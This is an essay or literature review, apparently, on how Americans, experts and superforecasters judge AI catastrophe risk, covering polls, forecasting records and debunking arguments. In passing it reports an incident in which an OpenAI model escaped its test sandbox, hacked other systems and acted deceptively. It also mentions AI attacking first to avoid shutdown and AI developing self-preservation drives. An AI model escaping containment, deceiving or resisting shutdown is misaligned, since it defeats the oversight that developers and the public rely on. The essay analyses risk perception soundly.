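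That study could easily have missed a gap like YouGov's. Three of the measures it used to predict average concern were overlapping questions about how conservative a person was, which makes the effect of any one harder to detect. For individual concerns, it disregarded correlations weaker than 0.15. A gap of 61 to 44 percent between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17, and including moderates would probably lower it further. The study is good evidence that Americans had not split deeply over AI by late 2025, but it is not good evidence that they agreed.

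Opinions about AI and the economy divided much earlier. A team led by Sophie Borwein published a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026, but the survey took place in November 2023, according to team member Magistro (2026) in *Mapping the Mindsets*. The team sorted about 6,000 Americans and Canadians into four groups: people who expected AI to assist workers, people who expected it to replace them, sceptics and the unsure. According to the study's preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, these beliefs already divided voters along party lines.

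In the same year, economic beliefs about AI followed party lines but concern about extinction did not, so people apparently did not have a single partisan attitude to AI that determined both. Even the economic beliefs did not fully match existing party programmes. People who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to support immigration restrictions, which are usually a cause of the right, but also automation taxes and heavy regulation.

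### Why only liberals became more worried

Most of the rise in concern among liberals must come from people who changed their minds, because political labels rarely change enough in three years to explain it. If 42 percent of the liberals from 2023 were still concerned, newcomers would have to make up a third of today's liberals to bring the total to 61 percent, even if all of them were concerned. If 80 percent of the newcomers were concerned, they would have to make up half.

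Conservatives may have followed politicians they trust, as voters who know little about an issue often do. Prominent Republicans have argued against restricting AI. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay about how to warn politicians of extinction, quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that regulation would put the United States behind China. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, describe two failed attempts by Republican leaders to stop states from regulating AI, and an executive order in which President Trump sought a light national policy instead. This opposition to regulation could have kept conservatives calm while AI became more capable and other people grew more concerned.

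But Republican voters have not followed their leaders on regulation. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 53 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They showed people a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether these details made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children.

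This is only weak evidence that leaders don't influence beliefs about extinction, since a voter can want to protect children from chatbots and still think an AI takeover is absurd. Republican politicians also disagree among themselves. Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers, and 44 percent agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. If the researchers had named the speakers to half of the participants, they could have measured how much the speaker's identity affected agreement.

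Distrust of technology companies that seem close to the government explains the timing better. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in a poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was 1 point. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was new to the poll, so it has no earlier gap to compare, but the contrast with OpenAI suggests that Democrats object to more than AI itself.

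The same article cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. A Democrat who expects the government to let companies take risks has a reason to think disaster more likely, apart from any wish to agree with other Democrats. If this explanation is right, the party out of power should usually be more worried. Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's surveys during most of Joe Biden's presidency. A change of government would provide a better test, because Republicans should then become more worried and Democrats less.

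Liberals and conservatives also follow different news, but none of these polls recorded what respondents had read or watched. Their experience of AI differs too. YouGov (2026) found in March that people who called themselves very liberal were more likely than the very conservative to have tried AI (71 against 61 percent) but less likely to use it regularly (18 against 28 percent). Liberals may use AI less regularly because they dislike it, or they may have stayed suspicious because they seldom use it.

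Occupation may also help explain why liberals have become more worried about AI since 2023. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 American counties with the most jobs exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and attributed this to where certain occupations are concentrated rather than to ideology. But those counties also had many exposed jobs in 2023, when liberals were no more worried about extinction than conservatives. Occupation can therefore explain the rise only if people have since become more aware of the threat to their jobs and connected it with larger dangers.

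Values deeper than party loyalty may also matter. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. They found that four values or dispositions helped to explain people's attitudes:

- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society
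- egalitarianism, a preference for greater equality of wealth, power and status
- a general aversion to risk
- scepticism about technology and the people who develop it

The statistical model rests on the assumption that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, and the survey included no question about extinction. Values this broad probably change too slowly to explain a 19-point rise in three years, but the values people connect with AI can change quickly. Liberals who care about equality may have become more hostile to AI as they came to associate it with a few very rich men, but this is a guess.

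Liberals became more worried between the two polls, but conservatives did not become less worried, so the trend does not look much like two groups moving to opposite positions out of loyalty. It is also unclear which group needs a psychological explanation, because the trend fits two accounts. AI became far more capable between the polls, so liberals may have been responding to events while something kept conservatives from doing so. Or liberals may have let their dislike of the industry raise their estimate of the danger.

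### Company heads as messengers

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) provides direct evidence that people are harder to persuade when they think the messenger belongs to the other side. In the experiment, a chatbot tried to correct people's beliefs. When a short message portrayed the chatbot as favouring the opposing party, it changed people's beliefs less and they argued back more. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to remain truthful, so the message seems to have worked by changing how people saw the chatbot. They tested only one family of models on an online sample.

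The consultancy Engagious tested warnings about AI on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In the first round, in late July 2026, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

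In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it during a test, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer saw future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

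The result fits poorly with the simple idea that people believe messengers from their own side. OpenAI had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, but its chief executive's warning helped to persuade liberals. Conservatives were unmoved even though Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024. Liberals may have heard the warnings as a confession by people they already distrusted, while conservatives may have heard them as a request for regulation or an advertisement. Because the script named all three men together, the test cannot show how participants would have reacted to any one of them.

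The improvement in the second round is also hard to attribute to the incident alone, because Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time. It replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people stupid, with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics less resistant by raising the objection before they could. Participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

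Engagious does not say how many people took part, who paid for the work or what the funder hoped to learn. The consultancy was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and it reported finding one. It also tested an optimistic script that it says was full of weak arguments, and someone who wanted that script to win might have written a stronger one.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which makes the messenger less important in practice. The policies included Department of Energy tests of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch". Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

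### Is talk of doom good for business?

The science writer Philip Ball shares the doubts that conservatives in those groups had about the executives. His essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the November 2026 issue of *Prospect*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public. In his account, the companies have drawn on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and presented their founders as geniuses whose work ordinary people cannot understand, with the danger of that work as proof of their genius. Ball says journalists treat the people who build AI as the authorities on it and seldom ask where their claims come from.

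Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to *A case for courage*, J.D. Vance made a related complaint from the political right, arguing that AI regulation would make it harder for new technology companies to compete with established ones. If so, an established company could profit from frightening legislators into passing strict laws.

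The idea that AI is dangerous is older than the AI companies, which rules out the simple version of the argument, that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. Samuel Butler and Alan Turing wrote about machines taking control long before any AI company existed, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded. Many of the people who now warn of extinction have nothing obvious to gain from AI sales. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies' main project.

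Some of the people giving warnings are harder to classify. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026. He wrote that unless alignment improves first, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that most people could then die. Campaigners outside the companies also promote their message professionally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

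Ball knows about most of these outsiders, and names Hinton, Coxon, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, so he doesn't accuse them of lying. He objects that the industry decides which questions people ask about AI and whom they regard as an expert. Listing warnings from outside the companies does not fully answer this objection, because outsiders can adopt the industry's assumptions without being paid to. But the warnings do show that the idea has sources and supporters the industry does not control, so "imposed" is too strong a word.

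### What a speaker's motive shows

If a speaker has a motive to make a claim, that is a reason to give their word less weight, but not a reason to think the claim is false. Someone who thinks executives would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real should not change their estimate of the risk when they hear such a warning, like Ben in the earlier example. Ball claims in his title that AI will not kill us, but his points about the industry's interests cannot establish that.

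A company's warning about its own product would be evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to give it when the product was harmless. The history of tobacco gives some reason to think they are. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer, so a company that openly calls its product deadly may not believe it. But cigarettes were already killing customers, and admitting it would have hurt sales. A warning about a future AI system does a company much less harm and can also be a boast about how powerful the system will be, so companies may give such warnings whether or not the danger is real.

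Listeners also judge sincerity by what speakers do. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and his company, Anthropic, continues to build AI. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster from a plane or a drug, though researchers may use such a figure to express great uncertainty about a new technology. A member of the public could reasonably conclude that Amodei does not mean it, but he could also mean it and believe that less careful rivals would build the same systems if Anthropic stopped. *An International Agreement* calls this a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all of them stopped but would gain little by stopping alone.

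Giving up a well-paid job, as Coxon did, is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech. But a sincere person can be wrong, and people who resign in protest may gain attention and admirers. Claims that AI is safe deserve the same scrutiny as warnings, since companies and investors profit when the public believes them.

A speaker's motive matters less when other people can check the claim. If OpenAI had only said that its model could break out of a test, a sceptic could have called that advertising. But an escape that affects other organisations leaves evidence they can examine, and they have no reason to flatter OpenAI. The incident is still much better evidence that developers can fail to contain a model than that AI will kill everyone, so the people in Engagious' groups who were horrified by it may have concluded more than it supports.

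## Lay forecasts compared with those of experts and superforecasters

Voters, company heads and safety researchers can all have motives that distort their view of AI. For questions about the next few years, researchers can avoid arguing about those motives by checking each group's predictions against events. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so researchers can only compare the public's answers with those of experts and superforecasters, who should know more but disagree with each other.

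### How the forecasting panel works

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public roughly once a month. The experts in the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, and they were joined by 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

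Most of the public sample had already worked on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. The institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. It also weighted the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party to match the American population. But weighting cannot correct for diligence, and people who will spend half an hour on forecasts for $8 are probably more careful than the average person who answers a pollster.

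Panel members can win prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no events, the institute uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30 percent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 10 percent instead, they can expect 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. An honest answer therefore gives the best expected score, whereas a respondent in an ordinary poll loses nothing by saying "likely" to express dislike of the industry. But the institute can't score a forecast about 2050 for decades, so the incentive is weakest for the questions that matter most here.

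### Slower progress and fewer accidents

The public usually expects less AI progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant faster progress. The public predicted less progress in 71 percent of them and more in 21 percent. For example, the median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10 percent of American work hours in 2030, while the median expert said 18 percent. Members of the public who had forecast more accurately in earlier studies did not consistently expect more progress than the rest, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap.

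One exception was a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The public's average answer was 26 percent, slightly above the experts' 23 percent. People may find a broad story of rapid progress easier to believe than the specific changes it would involve. However, the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so neither figure is simply the probability of rapid progress.

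The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about AI accidents and about the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. All figures below are medians except those in the last row.

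| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
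| Share expecting AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The public thought a serious accident less likely than the other groups did, and was also the least optimistic about AI. If liking for AI explained the differences between the groups, the affect heuristic would predict the opposite, with the groups that liked AI more seeing less risk. The forecasts make more sense if they depend on how powerful and widespread people expect AI to become. A technology that runs hospitals and power grids can do more good and cause worse accidents than one that drafts emails.

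Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Someone who associates dangerous AI with robots may not think of a software error that shuts down a power grid. The public may also prove right in expecting fewer accidents, since the period covered by the question has barely begun.

The ninth survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it is unclear whether the public's estimate was higher or lower.

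### The forecasts for the end of 2026

The software questions use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. When the eighth survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

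The other two medians were only 18 and 24 minutes above that figure and are almost certainly too low as well. In June, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of the preview on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model previously evaluated by METR could solve. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks whose results can be checked.

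It is hard to say how far off the forecasts were, because METR is running short of tasks difficult enough to find the limits of new models. In June, it could not put an upper bound on the abilities of Mythos 5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes measurement as a growing problem. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of time-horizon estimates, that it may skip some models.

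Specialists have made the same mistake. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time, an easier standard than 80 percent. By early March, METR's estimate of this task length had risen from about 5 hours to about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

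The panel's forecasts for eight-hour tasks imply that progress will slow sharply. According to Cotra, the length of task that AI could complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, AI would take less than a year to get from three-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. The public's median forecasts imply that this will take about ten years, the experts' about four and the superforecasters' about two. Respondents answered the two questions separately, so few can have done this calculation. Progress may yet slow, but it would have to slow very abruptly for the public to be right.

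Experts and superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds more than the public did as AI improved. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs most, while the public's estimate barely changed.

### High answers on extinction

The same pattern of low expectations does not hold for extinction, at least when the public answers in percentages. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The college graduates the institute surveyed gave 2 percent, about five times the superforecasters' figure. When the institute asked for odds instead, the graduates' answer was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'.

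Twenty-seven percent of voters told The Argument that AI would probably end humanity, while the panel's public gave a median 35 percent chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Both results can be accurate without anyone believing that extinction is likely and a much smaller disaster unlikely, because the median respondent is unlikely to be among the most worried quarter.

The ratio between the estimates for extinction and for a serious accident is also similar for the public and the experts. The graduates' figure for extinction was about one-seventeenth of the panel public's figure for a serious accident. The fraction was about one-twentieth for experts and less than one in 180 for superforecasters. These comparisons are rough, because they combine different people, different deadlines and surveys almost four years apart. They still suggest that superforecasters are the unusual group,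 because they think serious accidents are very likely but extinction is very unlikely.

AI has already improved faster than the public forecast, which is good evidence that the public underrates the speed of progress. The only evidence that the public misjudges accidents is that it disagrees with people who have studied the subject more. An ordinary person who gives a 2 percent chance of extinction is in line with the tournament's AI experts, so calling that answer inflated means trusting the superforecasters over those experts.

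### How accurate the tournament was

The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters between June and October 2022. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, according to a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. Experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance.

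Participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. Those who doubted extinction pointed out that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. Those who took it more seriously mentioned engineered diseases, and argued that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down and would need to succeed only once. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among several threats to humanity.

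By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models on mathematics problems, exam questions from many subjects, and long reading passages.

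| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The rapid improvement of language models explains all four of these results, so they should not count as separate failures. Participants also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024.

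Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, which is like coming third from last in a group of a hundred. But as individuals, the participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

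This record is a reason to trust the participants more than the public on near-term questions. It is a weaker reason to trust them on AI, where they did particularly badly, and it doesn't show which of the two groups to believe about extinction.

### Who counts as an expert

Expert forecasts depend on whom the researcher invites and who replies. People who like AI are more likely to build it, and people who worry about it are more likely to study its risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with anchoring and sensitivity to wording.

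In the institute's monthly panel, 28 percent of the experts who took part had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight and found that the results hardly changed. But the early surveys covered topics such as electricity use and drug discovery, and the same correction could make a larger difference to forecasts of catastrophe.

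Other groups of forecasters are less representative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose participants were recruited mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers and to believe the risk of an AI catastrophe was high. Their average forecast might be accurate, but it would be a mistake to present it as the view of the profession.

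*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a 2025 survey in which Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The share among everyone invited could range from about 4 percent, if all those who didn't reply disagreed, to about 94 percent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but with a 10 percent response rate, the true share could be far from 43 percent.

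Field's survey is more useful for showing that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, switch off and improve without much danger, while others see advanced AI as more like an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The sceptics were less familiar with safety research, but the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance with some justification. Even so, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they must include some who thought the risks overstated.

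Expert panels can also differ widely on near-term risk. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, participants judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's views and then answer again. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that all 24 risks remained above 5 percent even if people took practical steps to reduce them.

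In the institute's panel, by contrast, experts' medians imply only about a 15 percent chance of at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since a catastrophe in the Delphi study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or other harm. The 24 risks also overlap, so one disaster could count under several. But the gap is wide enough that anyone who compares the public with "the experts" should say which experts they mean.

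### Eight weeks of argument

If experts and superforecasters disagreed because they had not heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should have brought them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes such a discussion, held over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, exchanged arguments with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

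The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably severe, rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end. The concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many people said that the discussion was not what had changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. This is consistent with the survey at Harvard, where people who already knew the arguments changed their views least.

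The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

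Both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, mass death or widespread misery, were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

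The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived on their continents. Neither starting point is obviously irrational, and no measurement due by 2030 will show which is the better guide. The institute's report raises the possibility that motives also contributed, but the study was not designed to detect them. The study recruited people because they disagreed, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned experts, so the size of the gap between the groups is weak evidence about experts in general.

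### Why a good record does not settle the matter

The institute found no correlation between how accurately the tournament's participants answered 38 questions about the past few years and how likely they thought extinction was. Accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't help in deciding whose extinction estimates to believe. Forecasting skill could still matter, because participants were similar in accuracy, and 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends, may be too few to identify the best forecasters.

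A forecaster could be right about AI progress and still be wrong about extinction, because extinction also depends on what goals capable systems have and whether people can control them. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how far the estimates depend on progress. When asked to assume that AI able to fully replace human labour arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction risk from 0.225 to 1 percent, and experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated AI progress therefore have a reason to raise their estimates, but correcting that mistake would not bring them up to the experts' estimates.

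Researchers also cannot test extinction forecasts for calibration in the usual way, by comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, about a tenth of the events they call 10 percent likely take place. To distinguish a 3 percent risk from a 0.38 percent risk, researchers would need to observe about a hundred separate civilisations. The chance that all hundred survived the century would be 5 percent if the true risk in each were 3 percent, and 68 percent if it were 0.38 percent. With one civilisation, survival is by far the most likely result on either estimate.

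Humanity's survival to 2030 won't show which group forecast better, because both thought extinction by then was very unlikely. Experts gave it a 0.02 percent chance and superforecasters 0.0001 percent. The forecasts for 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and the difference would then be trivial. A forecast of 3 percent would have a Brier score of 0.0009, and a forecast of 0.38 percent would have a score of about 0.00001.

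The tournament's organisers tried to get around this by rewarding people who could predict what other participants would say about the distant future. The best at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk, with a median of 0.24 percent among the top experts and 0.088 percent among the top superforecasters. But there were only five people in the top expert group. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting one another, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts. Predicting what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, and if most participants were wrong about extinction in the same way, this method would have rewarded the error.

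## Whether emotional origins discredit a belief about AI risk

No forecasting record can show whose estimate of extinction risk is right, so people on each side often criticise how the other side came to its view. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* thought that the public had learned to fear AI from fiction and culture, and that the fear was therefore not a rational assessment of the danger. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth.

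1. Fear, and the salience of the subject in news and film, cause many people to believe that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. They would cause this belief whether or not the danger were real.
3. Someone who learns that a belief arose in this way is not justified in keeping it without other support.
4. Therefore, people who believe in AI catastrophe only because of fear and salience are not justified in believing it.

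Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, gives a general form of such arguments and uses fear as an example. In his example, Joe tells Jane that she believes some police officers are innocent of murder only because she is afraid of black people. Joe offers no evidence that the officers are guilty, only a reason for Jane to distrust how she reached her opinion.

### Does fear cause the belief, and would it do so anyway?

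The evidence that fear raises estimates of extinction risk is weak. In Johanna's experiment, frightened readers gave higher ratings, but the article may have persuaded them first and frightened them afterwards. Fear may also be only one cause among several. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent and would have said 9 percent in a calmer mood, the objection that fear influenced the belief counts against only three of those points.

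Many people also have reasons for their belief. Thurow concluded that psychological explanations of religion could discredit religious beliefs held without other support, but that most believers also rely on arguments. Similarly, explaining why someone is frightened of AI does not answer the argument that developers cannot reliably control a system's goals. But frightened people may look for arguments to support what they already feel, so giving an argument does not prove that a person's belief depends on it.

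Whether the fear would arise anyway depends on where it came from. Čapek published his play about murderous robots in 1920, so fear learned from fiction would exist whatever today's AI systems were like. But someone who became afraid when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment was reacting to an event that would have been less likely if developers could reliably contain their models. Most people's fear probably comes from both kinds of source. Jane's case is simpler, because her fear has nothing to do with whether the officers committed murder.

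Requiring that a belief would disappear if it were false is also a problem, because some justified beliefs would not. Thurow describes a drunk, unskilled darts player who throws a dart backwards over one shoulder. The player is justified in expecting to miss, but would expect the same if the dart were about to hit the bullseye. Every belief inferred from past experience, including most forecasts, could likewise persist if it were false. Even if AI were going to kill everyone in 2040, most people who now think it won't would still think so. A rule against all such beliefs would count against reassuring beliefs about AI as much as alarming ones.

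Thurow prefers to test whether a person formed the belief competently, an approach based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Competence requires a skill, a person in a fit state to use it, and a situation in which it works. Eyesight, for instance, is reliable for someone who is sober and alert in normal light. This test gives critics of fear a better argument, because fear may be a fairly good guide to wild animals and angry strangers, but nobody has had the chance to learn whether it is a good guide to superhuman machines. The same doubt applies to people who feel no fear when they think about such machines, since they are using the same skill in the same unfamiliar situation.

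### Unsupported is not the same as false

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies arguments against superhuman AI by arguing that no machine could be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that our ancestors had good reason to fear larger rivals, who could hurt them or steal their mates. It concludes that evolution is the true source of the belief in supersized machines, and that the belief must therefore be false. The evolutionary explanation might be correct, but ships and cranes are larger than humans, so the belief is true whatever its origin.

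A successful debunking argument removes one reason for a belief. The person should then return to whatever estimate their other evidence supports, which need not be low.

### What public alarm is worth as evidence

Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent and then learns that most of the public is alarmed. They should raise their estimate only to the extent that such alarm is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Nobody has measured this, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

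Suppose AI poses a real danger in 100 of 1,000 societies like ours and no such danger in the other 900. If the majority becomes alarmed in 90 percent of the endangered societies, that makes 90 alarmed societies. If films and news coverage also alarm the majority in 70 percent of the others, that adds 630. Of these 720 alarmed societies, 90, or 12.5 percent, are in danger. The table shows how this percentage changes if false alarms are less or more common.

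| Chance of majority alarm if the danger is unreal | Alarmed societies in real danger | Alarmed societies not in danger | Estimate after learning of alarm | Estimate after learning of calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 90 | 630 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row uses the debunking argument's assumption that people become alarmed equally often whether or not the danger is real. Learning about the alarm then leaves the estimate at 10 percent. The argument therefore doesn't support a critic's conclusion that the risk is negligible.

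A calm public would also be evidence. In the middle row, it would change the estimate more than an alarmed public would, because people that easily frightened would be expected to react to almost anything. This assumes that a real danger would alarm most people, but radon is a real danger and does not. If real and unreal dangers each alarmed most people half the time, a calm public would not be evidence either way.

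People can also count the same evidence twice. Someone whose 10 percent estimate of the risk already reflects the warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon should not raise it much on learning that those warnings worried the public. The publicity would probably have caused alarm even if the warnings were mistaken. Public alarm is therefore probably weak evidence for someone who already knows what the specialists think, and should raise their estimate by a few percentage points at most.

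### The same argument against calm

Someone who is worried about AI can turn the debunking argument around.

1. Optimism, unfamiliarity with the subject and financial interest cause many people to believe that AI will not cause a catastrophe.
2. They would cause this belief whether or not AI were safe.
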